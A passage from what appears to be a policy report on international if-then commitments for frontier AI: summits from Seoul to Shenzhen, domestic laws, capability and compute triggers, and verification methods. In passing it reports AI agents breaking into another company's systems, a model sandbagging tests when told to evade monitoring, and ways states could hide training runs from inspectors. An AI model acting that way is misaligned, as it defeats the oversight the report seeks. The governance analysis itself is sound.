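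Lewis warns that China might enter negotiations on AI to hamper the United States, which is a risk with any trigger. In talks on conventional arms, he says, China always took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A fixed limit on capability would hamper the United States even if China proposed nothing, because it would stop American companies first. Amodei's proposal to combine a slower pace with export controls would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have little reason to accept it. A rule that made every developer wait after each advance might be easier for both sides to accept, because it would slow them both without determining which one leads. But each government would have to trust the other's account of when a new model was finished.

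## What governments have promised, from Seoul in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

Governments took up the idea of thresholds in May 2024, almost four months before Karnofsky's first paper. At a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, as a last resort, not to build a model that exceeded them. Ministers then agreed to work on thresholds for governments. Their text is probably still the closest a large group of states has come to an if-then commitment, but it contains only the "if", and the governments never finished it.

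### What companies and ministers signed in Seoul

The companies' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) contsains both halves of an if-then commitment. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models came to them. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only after judging that safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below it. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could achieve this.

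The companies would set the trigger themselves, and could define it by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. They would consult their home governments "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing the risks. They could change their approach as the science developed, provided they gave public reasons. The text has no exception for a company racing a careless rival, although several of the companies later wrote one into their own frameworks.

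The companies agreed that their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The signatories included Zhipu AI in Beijing as well as the main American developers, so if the United States and China had agreed on a threshold, companies in both countries would already have accepted that their own should match it. No court could have enforced that commitment, but it would have given both governments a standard to hold their developers to while they prepared legislation.

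The next day, 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia "to identify thresholds" at which the risk from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. Their stated ambition was to develop proposals "for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris.

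A government that plans to help identify a threshold, and hopes to propose something for others to consider, has kept its word even if no threshold results. The UK government described the outcome more boldly in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which refers to countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The word "shared" does not appear in the ministers' sentences about thresholds.

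The ministers were more definite about the dangers. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or from one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Scientists had raised both concerns in Beijing two months earlier, and the first is close to the tripwire that Karnofsky described in September. Countries as different as the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya had now acknowledged both risks.

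However, the ministers did not promise to do anything if a model reached a threshold. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the press release that companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would work together to define where risks become severe. The ministers' passage on national rules mentions only "commercially or publicly available" models, which would leave out military systems and models that a laboratory kept for its own use. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, so any threshold the signatories agreed on would not have covered Chinese developers.

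### Paris and New Delhi

The companies delivered more than the governments did. More organisations had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Several published their frameworks around then. But by METR's count at least four of the original sixteen companies still had no framework in December 2025, and some existing frameworks lacked the conditions for halting development that signatories of the Seoul commitments had agreed to set.

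The governments produced no thresholds in Paris. About sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It was mostly about access to the technology, work and energy use, though it also noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The United States and Britain declined to sign, and their complaints were nearly opposite. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

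Some of the technical work went ahead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a public consultation on risk thresholds in 2024. That November, AI safety institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the EU formed a network, ran a first joint test and published common principles for assessing risk. This was useful preparation, but it gave governments no figure or definition to adopt.

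The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was even further from the Seoul plan. More than eighty countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States and China, but it was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Leading companies also made new voluntary commitments on publishing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Neither the declaration nor the commitments included a capability trigger.

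Politics explains part of this failure. The Biden administration had signed the Seoul statement, and President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. But the promise was also badly designed. The ministers did not assign the job to any organisation, and each summit's host could choose a different agenda. By contrast, when states adopted the ozone convention, they also asked the UN Environment Programme to convene a working group on the planned protocol.

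### Where the idea became domestic law

Some governments have imposed rules of this kind, or parts of them, on companies. The EU and California have gone furthest. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and China has regulated generative AI services since 2023.

| Rules | What brings them into play | What a developer must do | Must it hold back a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
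| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, then tiers of risk that the company defines | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP and, for the main duties, annual revenue above $500 million; then thresholds that the company defines | Publish a framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Only if its own framework requires this |
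| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks; monitor and respond to incidents | Not expressly |
| China's measures on generative AI | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm | In practice, until the authorities accept the registration |

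The EU's version is the closest to a full if-then commitment. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs has a recognised way to show it complies with the AI Act. The company must define measurable tiers for four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so the company has to decide in advance what it would do about a more dangerous model. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

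The company writes the tiers, but it is no longer the only judge of whether it has kept its commitments. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to withdraw a model from the European market. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must show another way that it complies with the Act. The main gap is that the Act exempts systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and might not cover a model that an American company uses only for internal research in the United States.

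California's law requires less. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also describe its safeguards and consider them before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. It must then follow what it has published or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. Senate Bill 1047, which was vetoed, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

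A developer in California can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, and it did not require Anthropic to keep that promise. The law's most important lesson for agreements between states is probably that requiring a company to keep its current promise does little to stop it from making a weaker one.

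The two laws also differ over which incidents trigger a report, even though the jurisdictions are friendly and have similar aims. The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying out its own weights. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but it counts a theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so lawyers could argue about whether California's definition covered it.

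The trigger in the Chinese measures is a service's possible influence on the public, and the assessment is largely about content. A national framework from September 2025 is closer to the subject of if-then commitments. It discusses the loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it suggests grading risks partly by a system's capability. But it is guidance and has no capability test that would oblige a developer to stop. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry association. These cover testing, security and transparency but do not include the Seoul text's thresholds for intolerable risk.

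None of these rules depends on what other countries do, but they matter for an agreement because they give the European Commission, at least, part of the legal power it would need to keep a promise to other states. In the United States, the federal government would have to negotiate an agreement, but California enforces the law described here. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

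### The Washington summit of September 2026

Trump nevertheless agreed to talk about AI risks with China during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House announced that the two governments would set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements.

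The American and Chinese statements differed mainly in what they called the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so it does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's summary of what both have accepted.

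The channel could have come with a simple if-then commitment to warn the other side promptly if a serious incident occurred. Officials had discussed early warnings at talks in New York before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but neither government published a definition of an incident or a promise to report one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

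Like the present channel, the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 came with no duty to use it. In 1971 they added an agreement to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side whose weapon was involved would also try to make it harmless. The 1971 agreement thus set a trigger and two duties, even though the two rivals shared very little else.

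A duty to report could matter in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. A government whose laboratory had lost control of a model would have even more reason to stay silent, since it might be embarrassed or afraid of revealing what the model could do. A duty to report would not guarantee a call, but it would let the other side point to silence as a breach.

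The channel was still worth having, because officials who meet regularly could eventually agree on a definition of an incident, which leaders at a three-day summit were unlikely to do. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make relations more durable. China's Foreign Ministry said separately that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

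### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Before the meeting, the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would use a dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Sharing tests would be a practical step towards an if-then commitment, because governments that test models differently will disagree about whether a model has reached a trigger. However, Bessent was describing a plan, and he spoke only for the United States.

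After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed the technology and thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). This account of an agreement comes from Trump alone. Even if Xi confirmed it, the phrase contains no trigger and no duty, so a government could not break the promise.

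On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, by contrast, publicly called on the United States and China to address security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump's two statements may be consistent, since he could accept a narrow understanding with China while rejecting rules that apply to everyone. That would favour small bilateral commitments over a broad treaty.

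Bessent gave a more specific account of what the presidents had agreed about armed forces. In a television interview the next day, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

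If Beijing confirms this promise, it would be a red line, so it needs no capability trigger. Both governments did confirm a narrower precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments that already intend to keep officers in charge give up little by making these promises, and either promise would be very hard for the other side to verify. Their value is probably that they make it harder for either military to argue later that it must remove people from decisions because its rival has done so.

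Three days before the meeting, the US government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He may be right that the understanding and the competition can coexist, as arms control and the arms race did for decades. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

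### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

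Only the guardrail on incidents has anything like a trigger, and it would only require developers to report. The announcement does not specify how quickly they must report, or to whom. It is much more precise where the government plans to legislate. Burnham's planned cybersecurity law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that cut corners.

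Burnham warned of a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. That point could serve as a trigger, but he did not propose what governments should do if a developer approached it. If the compact obliged developers to stop there until independent experts had approved their safeguards, it would be an if-then commitment. As it stands, a government can endorse the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" without deciding when to intervene.

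The advice Burnham had received makes this gap more serious. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. A duty to wait is most useful in this situation, because an agreement that only required developers to use the best available safeguards would let them continue even though those safeguards might fail.

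The institute was to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the Miami summit, and these could contain the thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have by early 2025. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those that could not otherwise check a developer's results. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), his government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Britain would therefore be asking other countries to accept limits that it could not yet impose on developers in Britain.

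Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports Britain's attempt to lead but argues that it needs the United States and China to join. The G20 includes both countries, unlike the group that signed in Seoul. It works by consensus and issues declarations rather than treaties. In Johannesburg in 2025, the other members adopted a declaration while the United States boycotted the summit, but a declaration on frontier AI without the United States would achieve little. Given Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, a text he could sign would probably have to be about incidents and testing, and would have to avoid the word "regulation".

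### Does it take a crisis?

One could conclude from this record that governments will accept real limits only after a disaster. Lewis's argument about the Cuban Missile Crisis lends some support to this, since he thinks rivals must first see the same threat. Chernobyl is an even closer case. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders and endanger them. The convention has a clear trigger and a clear duty, and the Soviet Union joined it.

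The events of 2026 give this view some support. The channel between Washington and Beijing came about two months after the July incident at OpenAI, and Burnham spoke days after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that he believed AI tools had enabled. Developers were also appealing for a slowdown in the same period, so it is hard to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the lobbying. But leaders who had shown little interest in AI safety at Paris were now discussing it with each other.

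They agreed under this pressure to something weaker in form than ministers had signed in calm conditions. The Seoul statement of May 2024 at least connects named capabilities with the idea of a threshold, and there had been no serious AI disaster by then. The EU and California did not wait for one either. A sceptic can fairly answer that Seoul was easy because governments gave up nothing, and that only fear will persuade states to accept a promise that might stop their own companies. However, the European code can already stop a company from selling a model.

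A crisis may also fail to produce an agreement, or produce one late. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet countries adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United States. They left the most disputed part, on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits, to a later annex. An AI disaster might divide governments further. If AI agents of uncertain origin shut down a country's power grid, its government might suspect an attack by a rival before an accident, and would then have little desire to negotiate about safety. Some of the harm might also be irreversible.

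Negotiators completed a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl explosion, in large part because they could work from existing guidelines. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published these voluntary guidelines in 1985, after experts had worked out which events a country should report and what information others would need. Few governments had paid much attention to them before the accident. As of early December 2026, governments had no comparable text for AI because they had not written the thresholds they had planned in Seoul.

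## Which triggers and obligations would hold between states

Governments writing such an agreement would have to settle what triggers an obligation, what a state must then do, who decides that the trigger has been met, and who checks that states comply. Existing frameworks, laws and proposals differ widely on these questions.

| Case | Trigger | Obligation | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
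| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A model reaches the High or Critical level | Safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt until they are specified | The company | The company, with some outside assessors |
| EU code of practice | Tiers of risk, for models above 10^25 FLOP | Make the risk acceptable, or restrict or withdraw the model | The company, subject to the European Commission | The Commission |
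| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Thresholds for severe risk, never written | None | Governments, with companies and others | Nobody |
| Scientists' Venice statement, 2024 | Early-warning capability thresholds | A high-confidence safety case before going further | National authorities and independent experts | An international body sets the standards |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | An institute finds a model's risk unacceptable | The state pauses that model | AI security institutes | The institutes and inspectors |
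| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Training compute above 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above the lower figure, prohibition above the higher | A council led by the United States and China | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |
| Wagman's proposal, 2026 | Warning indicators run ahead of safeguards | Slow or pause specified steps | The two governments | Partly outside evaluators |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | An incident, undefined | None | Each government | Nobody |

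Only the first two rows describe obligations already in force, and in both the developer makes the first judgement about its own model. Rival states would probably not accept that from each other. They would want a trigger that the other side can observe, that is hard to evade, and that still means roughly the same thing after a few years.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is the one most closely tied to the danger itself, but a rival state can only partly observe whether it has been met. A foreign institute can test any model on sale, although the model's safeguards may hide what it could do without them. It can't test a model that stays inside a laboratory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the outside world cannot see what happens there. Anthropic proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself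 performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. It has published its own figures, but another government would still need a reason to believe them.

The developer can also influence the result by putting little effort into a test, or by delaying it until the work that a bad result would stop is finished. A model may even underperform without the developer's involvement, as Astra could when testers told it to evade monitoring. An agreement would therefore need to fix the date, effort and tools for each test, as well as the score that triggers an obligation.

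Tests for a dangerous capability become outdated quickly, even though its definition can last for years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once every leading model passes a test, the test no longer separates a model near the trigger from one far beyond it. Negotiators could define the capability in the treaty and put the tests in an annex that experts may change.

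One way to keep measuring progress after models score near the maximum on individual tests is to combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their method gives each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and predicts the model's score from the difference between the two. A government could build such a scale from published results without anyone's permission, which would make it attractive for a trigger based on the speed of progress.

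In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but when the pace had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. That false alarm rate is tolerable if an alarm only starts an investigation, but no state would agree to halt its laboratories on such evidence. The scale also leaves out any model that nobody outside the laboratory has tested.

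Some companies instead use triggers based on outcomes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the developer names outcomes it would consider intolerable and tests whether its model could uniquely enable someone to bring them about. The word "uniquely" is a problem between states, because once a developer in one country has released a model that gives the same dangerous help, no later model can meet the trigger in any country.

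### How a compute threshold ages

Compute is easier for a rival to observe than capability, but a fixed amount of it produces a more capable model every year.

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. In their model, capability equals *k* times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term *b* for the quality of the algorithms. From families of Llama models trained in the same way, they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

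Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. After two years at this rate, a run of that size would produce a model that would once have taken 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 36 times as much. A developer could stay just under the limit and still build something far more capable than the negotiators meant to allow. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, the parties would have to lower it by about 14 percent a month, to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years.

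The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, Ho and colleagues found anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year. After two years, a run of 10^25 FLOP might therefore match an earlier run of anywhere from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. A formula that lowered the threshold automatically would probably be wrong, so somebody would have to revise the threshold based on evidence. Under Miotti's draft treaty, the threshold would drift sixfold between annual meetings. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would keep the drift to about 35 percent.

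Lowering the threshold creates a second problem, because smaller runs need fewer chips and are easier to hide. The figures in the MIRI draft imply that one H100 chip can do about 10^15 useful operations a second. At that speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need just over three years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then two years later the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 32 days. If it improved threefold a year, the cluster would need about four months. Scher and colleagues doubted that intelligence agencies could reliably find a cluster of this size.

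This is already a concern, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. In a forum comment in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Someone replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, the margin between what inspectors can find and what is dangerous seems much smaller than the treaty drafts assumed.

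A developer can also get round a compute threshold without hiding anything, by training a small model on the answers of a larger one (distillation) so that the final training run uses little compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for a similar reason. Even if an agreement used compute only to choose which models the institutes examine, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, it would need another rule to catch small models that turn out to be dangerous.

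### Incidents and institutes' findings

An incident is a much simpler trigger, and a model's escape from its laboratory will mean the same thing in 2030 as in 2026. If the model reaches other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, a rival state may learn of the escape without any inspection.

With a trigger based on incidents, a state can hide any incident that staff contain on site. The trigger also gives a developer a reason to monitor its models less closely, because it can't report incidents it doesn't notice. If the harm is irreversible, the trigger comes too late to prevent it.

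A finding by an AI security institute can reflect all this evidence, and experts can update their methods without a new treaty. But a rival state sees only the verdict, and may suspect that a government pressed its own institute to clear a valuable model. If a foreign institute could order the halt, the developer's government would suspect that institute of trying to stop a competitor.

A joint review could reduce both suspicions. If either side's institute made a finding, experts from both sides would review it by a short deadline, and development above an agreed level would wait for the result. The deadline would be important because OpenAI needed more than three weeks to confirm its own first warning about Astra.

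### What each kind of check can see

Whatever the trigger, governments would have to verify both the computing that a state declares and the absence of undeclared computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates these two tasks. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the training described and has the properties claimed for it. They must also show that nobody used the known data centres for anything else and that there are no hidden ones.

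Chip tracking mainly helps investigators find hidden data centres. Manufacturers and sellers report who receives each chip, and investigators compare these reports with customs and financial records. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Tracking shows how many chips a country has, but not what they are computing, and it misses chips smuggled before the records began.

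Satellites and infrared cameras can find large buildings with heavy cooling and their own power supply, but they can't distinguish training from ordinary use. Belfield argued in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) that a cluster using a gigawatt would make economic sense only for training a frontier model. That may no longer be true, because companies now need enormous clusters to serve customers and run AI agents. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

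Inspectors inside a data centre can learn much more. The MIRI draft suggests that they rerun declared work. They would take saved copies of a model from two points in its training and repeat the steps between them. If the result matches the later copy, the declared code and data probably did produce the model. Power meters can show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. Devices on the cables between chips could check for traffic that doesn't fit the declaration, and future chips could securely record their own activity.

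These methods are not ready for use between hostile states. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The methods would also have to protect the inspected company, since equipment that can read a model's training could help someone steal the model.

People are the most readily available source of information about violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. It estimates one to four years for a more ambitious method, in which an AI system examines secret data and reveals only a conclusion that is safe to share. Interviews and whistleblowers could expose any kind of violation, but only if someone who knows about it is willing to talk. A government that uses a small, loyal team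 and threatens its members' families might keep a violation secret for a long time.

Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible of four broad verification methods, followed by remote sensing, inspections and checks built into hardware. The methods that reveal the most about a model are generally the least ready. For now, a compute limit would be easier to verify than a capability limit, though it would become outdated sooner.

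Capability limits also depend on each state accepting the other's test results, which is called mutual recognition. This requires the institutes to use comparable tests and to show that they tested the same model that the developer is using. Openly released models are an easier place to start. American and Chinese testers could download the same weights, run their tests separately and compare the results, without either government revealing a secret. If they disagreed about a model that both could examine completely, they would be unlikely to agree about a model that only one side could see.

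### Notification and its precedent in public health

Notification is the least burdensome obligation for a state, followed by shared testing, securing weights, withholding release and pausing development. The order is different when the obligations are ranked by how easily a rival can check them.

A state could notify others before a training run as well as after an incident. Belfield's 2025 paper lists what a company might report beforehand, including the expected dates, compute, type of data and level of capability. Other governments could check these items against one another and ask about any mismatch, because the compute and data used should roughly predict a model's performance. Companies may object that competitors could infer from the dates and compute when a product is coming, so governments would have to keep some of this information among themselves.

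For incidents, the International Health Regulations are a useful precedent. States rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding that an event on its territory may be an international emergency. To decide, its officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
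- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two positive answers are enough to require a report, and a few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported. The government doesn't have to establish that there is an emergency, because the WHO's director-general decides that. The trigger is deliberately easy to meet and creates only a light duty.

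A similar list of questions for AI could cover whether a model acted outside its limits, whether it reached systems belonging to others, whether the effects could cross a border, and whether staff had trouble stopping it. The answers to the first two questions would have been enough to require a report of OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The American and Chinese governments have no such list for their new channel. ABC News reported that the Chinese statement after the Washington summit was one page long and light on details.

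The health regulations also show how notification fails. The WHO first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from information online. It asked China for confirmation the next day and received a reply on 3 January. The regulations require a first answer within 24 hours, but there was no penalty for the late reply. Almost two years later, scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and many governments responded by banning flights from the region.

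An agreement on AI should include a right like the WHO's to act on unofficial reports, so that states gain less by staying silent. It should also protect a state that reports promptly. For instance, the parties could promise not to use a report as grounds for new chip restrictions for a certain period. Otherwise a government would have good reason to wait until it was sure the news would come out anyway.

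### The more expensive obligations

Shared testing is riskier for a state, because the tests can reveal what it fears and what its models can do. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a certain kind of network shows the other side which networks its rival worries about. Participation is easy to check because the testers either receive the model or don't, but it is harder to know whether they received the strongest version.

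Securing weights against theft costs money and slows researchers down, but a state has a strong reason to do it whatever other states do. That makes it a good subject for an agreement, because the agreement would depend much less on trust. RAND defines five security levels. The third should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the fifth is meant to stop the best foreign intelligence services. According to Belfield, no company had reached even the third level in 2024.

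This obligation is hard to verify because no government would show a rival's inspectors how it protects its most valuable model. A third country might do the inspection, or each state could certify its own developers and the others would have to take its word. The second option is weak, but a state that lies about its security mostly harms itself, unless a terrorist group steals the model and uses it against other states.

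Withholding a release can cost a company billions of dollars in sales, yet it is the easiest of these obligations to check because anyone can see whether a model is on the market. But like the release tests Amodei proposed in June, this obligation would not cover a model that only a laboratory or an army used.

Pausing development is the most burdensome obligation and one of the hardest to verify. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a milder version that inspectors could measure. Each company would record what all its chips were doing, have an independent auditor check the record, and limit the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI research by about a year.

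Companies could still use their chips to serve customers or do safety research, which makes the proposal more attractive than a complete halt and easier to enforce in small steps. But Dean and Larsen concede that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic form of auditing. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means percentage points of the company's total compute, a developer that reported 15 percent might really be using 21 percent.

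The parties would also have to agree on what counts as making a model more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They would be willing to remove the exemptions for narrow safety research and for products if inspectors found them too hard to apply. That would be sensible between states, because neither an American nor a Chinese inspector can be expected to accept an assurance from the other country's laboratories that a large experiment is only about safety.

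### Military projects, open models and non-parties

A state could evade any of these obligations through a secret military project. Governments often exempt their armed forces, as the EU did in its AI Act, and no rival would accept a pause that stopped companies but let the army continue. An agreement would therefore have to apply to computing facilities whoever owns them. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a method called managed access, in which a state may cover sensitive equipment or remove secret papers as long as it satisfies inspectors in some other way that it is complying. A state might, for example, allow power meters in a military data centre while keeping the purpose of the centre's ordinary work secret.

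Inspections would help only with sites the inspectors know about. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and a military project could fall below that scale as algorithms improve. Promises about use, such as the one reported from Shenzhen, are even harder to check. Governments would have to rely on spies and defectors for much of this information, as they did during the Cold War.

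Since nobody can recall published weights, a trigger for an open model must take effect before release, with a larger buffer than for a model that the company can withdraw. The compute threshold would also have to be low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match either model a year later with less than 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft begins to prohibit training.

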